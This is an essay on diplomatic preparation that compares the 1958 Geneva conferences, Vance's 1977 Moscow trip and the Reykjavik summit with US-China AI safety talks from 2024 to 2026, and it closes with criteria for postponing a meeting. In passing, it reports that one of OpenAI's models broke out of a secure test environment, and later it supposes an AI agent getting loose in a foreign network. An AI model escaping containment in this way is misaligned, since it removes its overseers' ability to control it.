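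This was foreseeable. TASS's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958) reproduces a message that Moscow sent to the American embassy on the conference's opening day. In it, Moscow called discussion of surprise attack "useless" without steps toward disarmament, and pointed out that it had taken this position in July, September and again on 1 November. The Western governments could have added some disarmament to the agenda or postponed the conference, but better charts of inspection zones would not have helped.

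The delegates argued about the agenda for more than five weeks and adjourned on 18 December without setting a date to resume. Kuznetsov told reporters that the West had turned the conference "into a means of preparing a surprise attack" by seeking control posts from which to gather military information, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*.

The Soviets seem to have read the mismatch as bad faith. The conference may have strengthened that suspicion but did not create it. Moscow radio had made nearly the same accusation on the opening day, citing American newspaper reports that Washington hoped to learn about Soviet missiles.

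The conference never reconvened, but the Western side came away convinced that future talks would have to consider disarmament, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an official history. George Kistiakowsky, an American delegate who became President Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that inspection was not enough because there was no way to monitor submarines carrying missiles. He thought disarmament would be a better solution, which was fairly close to what Kuznetsov had been saying.

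### The Conference of Experts

Another Geneva conference, held from 1 July to 21 August 1958, had gone much better. Scientists from eight countries discussed how to detect secret nuclear tests, though the conference's purpose was ambiguous from the start. In April, Eisenhower had written to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that such studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect." According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet government took this to mean that the technical talks were a formality before an inevitable treaty, whereas the US government meant that the talks would determine whether a treaty was feasible.

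The delegations reflected this difference. The Americans sent scientists with three fairly junior diplomats to observe, while the Soviet team included Semyon Tsarapkin, a very senior diplomat. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told reporters that he did not expect the scientists to need political guidance.

Underground tests were the main difficulty, because a small explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments. The experts had data from only one contained underground test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as small as one kiloton. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts, which he thought would identify 90 percent of events of five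 kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan and called it "workable and effective".

Formal negotiations on a test ban opened on 31 October. The delegates quarreled over the agenda for three weeks, then went ahead without one, so governments can negotiate without an agreed agenda if they want to badly enough.

New data created a harder problem, because American underground tests that October suggested the proposed network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons, not five. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told senior officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. Dulles wanted to keep the results private and let Moscow take the blame if the talks failed, but in January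 1959 the American negotiator told Tsarapkin about the findings.

For months the Soviet government refused to discuss the new data. It finally sent scientists to a second round of technical talks in November 1959. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, their leader, Yevgeny Fedorov, treated the 1958 report as a binding document. He compared American attempts to interpret the report's section on instruments to arguments over the Bible.

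The two sides then drew different conclusions from the same explosions. Both tried to relate an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, M:

- the American scientists used M = 3.65 + log Y;
- the Soviet scientists used M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. An explosion with a weaker signal is harder to distinguish from an earthquake, because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year would be at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000.

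Barth found that every scientist's position ultimately matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was desirable. The experts could not write a joint conclusion and attached three separate national statements to their report. Barth found no evidence in the official records that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, and the uncertainty was large enough for both sides to be sincere.

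Richards and Zavales cite measurements from 1981 that put a one-kiloton explosion at the Nevada test site at about magnitude 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two estimates, although the magnitude scales may not match perfectly. The American worries were far too pessimistic. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China might be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, but the true figure was approximately zero.

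The 1958 experts' report is the best historical example of an early technical finding becoming a political commitment. The Soviets had accepted it as the basis for a treaty, so they saw every correction as an attempt to escape one. The experts' mistake was omitting a procedure for revising the report, such as a joint review after every new underground test. Without one, the Americans appeared to change the terms by themselves, and the Soviets had an excuse to ignore the data. Agreeing early was not the mistake, since the network the experts recommended would have worked better than they thought.

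It is much less clear that this quarrel prevented a comprehensive test ban. Within three months of the failed technical talks, the Soviet Union had accepted most of a new American plan to ban only tests above a set magnitude, and had agreed to joint research. In May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane, and the two governments still disagreed about inspections. The 1963 treaty left underground testing legal, and more than 1,500 underground tests followed over three decades.

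The technical work survived. According to Barth, the dispute led Washington to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. The seismic network for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has 170 stations, about the number Penney proposed.

### Vance in Moscow and Reagan in Reykjavik

In November 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed at Vladivostok to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers. When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to him that the next treaty should build on that agreement. Carter wanted deeper cuts and said so in public. In late March, with little advance notice, his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took to Moscow a proposal to lower the limit to between 1,800 and 2,000 and cut the largest Soviet missiles from about 300 to 150. Vance had a more modest alternative ready,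 but Brezhnev rejected both within days.

As in 1958, the other side had put its objection in writing before the meeting. Public positions also hardened. Vance told reporters in Moscow about the rejection, and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, responded by holding a rare press conference, where he accused Washington of seeking a one-sided advantage.

The damage to the talks themselves was short-lived. Before Vance left, the two sides agreed to set up working groups on other subjects, including a nuclear test ban and anti-satellite weapons. In May, about seven weeks later, he and Gromyko agreed on a new framework for the treaty, and the two presidents signed SALT II in June 1979.

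The delay may have prevented ratification. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on the treaty, and the Senate never approved it. A quicker deal on the Vladivostok terms might have reached the Senate before the invasion. But negotiators spent most of the two years after May 1977 on hard questions about cruise missiles, bombers and verification, which would have taken a long time anyway.

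The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 is even harder to reconcile with the claim that bad preparation ruins later work. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested the meeting only about three weeks beforehand and presented it as preparation for a later summit in Washington, but he arrived with sweeping proposals. Within two days he and Ronald Reagan were discussing the abolition of nuclear weapons. The talks then collapsed over limits on testing American missile defenses, and the two leaders left without signing anything.

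Overnight between the two days, however, experts led by Paul Nitze and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had agreed on limits of 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers for each side, which later appeared in the START treaty of 1991. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on medium-range missiles to missile defense, and in December he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing the medium-range missiles.

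Although the Reykjavik summit itself was poorly prepared, its negotiators could draw on earlier technical work. American and Soviet negotiators had been discussing the same weapons in Geneva since March 1985, so Nitze and Akhromeyev already knew what counted as a warhead or a launcher for the purposes of a treaty, and roughly what the other side would accept. The AI delegations have no comparable definitions or unfinished drafts, so their experts would have much less to work with if their leaders improvised a bold agreement overnight.

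### What Geneva did and did not damage

The Geneva meeting of May 2024 left some suspicion, but there is little sign that it blocked later contact. McGuire still holds the Chinese complaints about chips against Beijing, and Singer begins the case for new talks by calling the first ones a failure. But Beijing agreed in principle to another round three months after Geneva, and the presidents made their nuclear statement in November. When official talks resumed in 2026, neither government publicly asked for anything to make up for 2024.

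The change of administration explains more of the gap. Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva meeting and the New York session of September 2026, and Trump was president for 20 of them. The White House lost interest in a safety dialogue, and the officials who had led the American delegation left. The talks might have lapsed even if the 2024 meeting had been perfectly prepared.

A second round could have taken place in the last eight months of the Biden administration, but it didn't. One reason may be tension over Taiwan, which had led Beijing to suspend the nuclear arms talks, though not the AI talks. Another may be that Chinese officials knew an American election was coming and had little reason to invest in working with people who might be gone by January. The poor first meeting may also have contributed, since neither side had made enough progress to feel any urgency about a second.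 The public record doesn't show which of these reasons mattered.

The timing of the revival also suggests that interest mattered more than hurt feelings. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on 7 April 2026 the turning point, because it showed that a model could find software flaws that experts had missed. Five weeks later the presidents agreed to talk. Singer is likewise optimistic because of China's newer safety work, not because the problems from Geneva were fixed.

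Geneva's main weakness was probably that the delegations did not create a working group or exchange a document that specialists could keep improving. An American official taking office in January 2025 therefore had no ongoing work to continue or cancel. The SALT negotiators, by contrast, had standing delegations and draft texts, which helped the talks survive a change of president and then Cyrus Vance's unsuccessful visit to Moscow.

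### The summit of September 2026

In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026), former Biden administration official Jeffrey Prescott harshly criticized this year's diplomacy for attempting so little. He contrasted the September state dinner with the news from the AI companies. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of a secure test environment. Prescott wrote that if a serious incident came before meaningful action, people would remember the summit as "a fatal blunder".

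Prescott also doubted that the new hotline was substantial. It might be only an agreement between Bessent and He Lifeng to answer each other's calls, or a more formal plan that neither Trump nor Beijing had clearly approved. The second possibility now looks less likely, since both governments included the hotline in their published results.

Prescott blames the thin results on what Trump wanted. Two days before the summit, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in", and afterwards said he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". The headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) also described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. If Prescott is right, another month of preparation would not have produced limits on AI, because Trump did not want them.

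Poor preparation better explains the gaps in what the presidents did approve. Trump's own officials proposed the incident channel, but only four days before the summit. Haste therefore probably explains the missing definition of an incident better than lack of interest does.

An empty summit also carries a different risk from a bad one, because it can lead leaders and the public to think the problem is being dealt with. In September, nobody walked out and no expert finding became a fixed commitment. But a company that finds its model inside a foreign network might assume that Washington has a way to tell Beijing, when nobody has decided who would send the message.

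### Signs of trouble

Some of the warning signs in these cases appeared weeks before a meeting, while officials could still change the agenda, but others appeared only once the delegates were in the room.

| Sign | Where it appeared | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The other government has already rejected the meeting's premise in writing. | The surprise attack conference and Vance's trip | Change the agenda or postpone |
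| Each side describes the purpose differently. | Both 1958 conferences | Agree on one sentence about the purpose before anyone travels |
| A large new proposal arrives with little notice. | Moscow in 1977 and Reykjavik | Give it to the experts, and avoid rejecting it in public |
| Delegates spend the opening session arguing about the agenda. | The surprise attack conference and the test ban talks of 1958 | Start with an item that both sides want to discuss |
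| Experts divide entirely by nationality over a question of method. | The technical talks of 1959 | Publish the shared data and list what new evidence would settle the question |

A late proposal is the least reliable sign, because late proposals preceded both a quick failure in 1977 and a treaty in 1987. A written objection is the most useful sign, because it is easy to check and leaves time to act.

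### Whether to postpone

Four questions should be enough to decide whether to hold a first technical meeting as planned:

1. Do the two governments' written descriptions of the purpose allow the same conversation?
2. Is there at least one item on which each side is sending someone who knows the subject and may speak about it?
3. If the experts agree on a technical finding, do both governments accept a procedure for correcting it?
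4. Is there a date for the next session, and a named person on each side responsible for it?

If the answer to either of the first two is no, the meeting should be postponed. If only the correction procedure is missing, the meeting can go ahead, but the experts should call their results provisional and avoid issuing joint findings. The delegations can settle the date and the names before they leave.

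The two descriptions of the purpose of the exchange that was due in November 2026 are compatible, though very general. The public record does not contain answers to the second and fourth questions, but officials who have seen the private papers can answer them in a few minutes.

Waiting is also risky, mainly because a postponed meeting may never happen, like the second round planned in 2024. At the earlier rate of one suspension over Taiwan every four years, a three-month delay carries about a 6 percent risk of another. Ministers can also change jobs or lose interest, and a dispute over chips or the trade truce can displace the meeting.

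In this invented example, a good meeting is worth 10 points and the planned one has a 50% chance of going well. The table shows the chance of success a postponed meeting would need in order to be worth as much as going ahead now.

| Chance that the postponed meeting never happens | If a bad meeting costs 4 points | If a bad meeting costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 54 percent | 57 percent |
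| 40 percent | 64 percent | 77 percent |

The less harm a bad meeting does, the more a delay must improve the next one to be worthwhile. Most of the cases here suggest that the harm is real but that governments can recover from it if they still want an agreement, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth for an exchange of practices. Postponement then makes sense only to fix a specific problem, such as a purpose the other side has rejected or a delegation with no experts, and not just to allow more time to prepare.

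The calculation leaves out what might happen during the delay. If an AI agent got loose in a foreign network in those three months, the two governments would have to improvise their first conversation about it. Work on the incident channel should therefore continue even if the technical session is postponed. Officials who postpone the session should announce the new date at the same time and keep exchanging papers, so that their experts have something to discuss when they meet.
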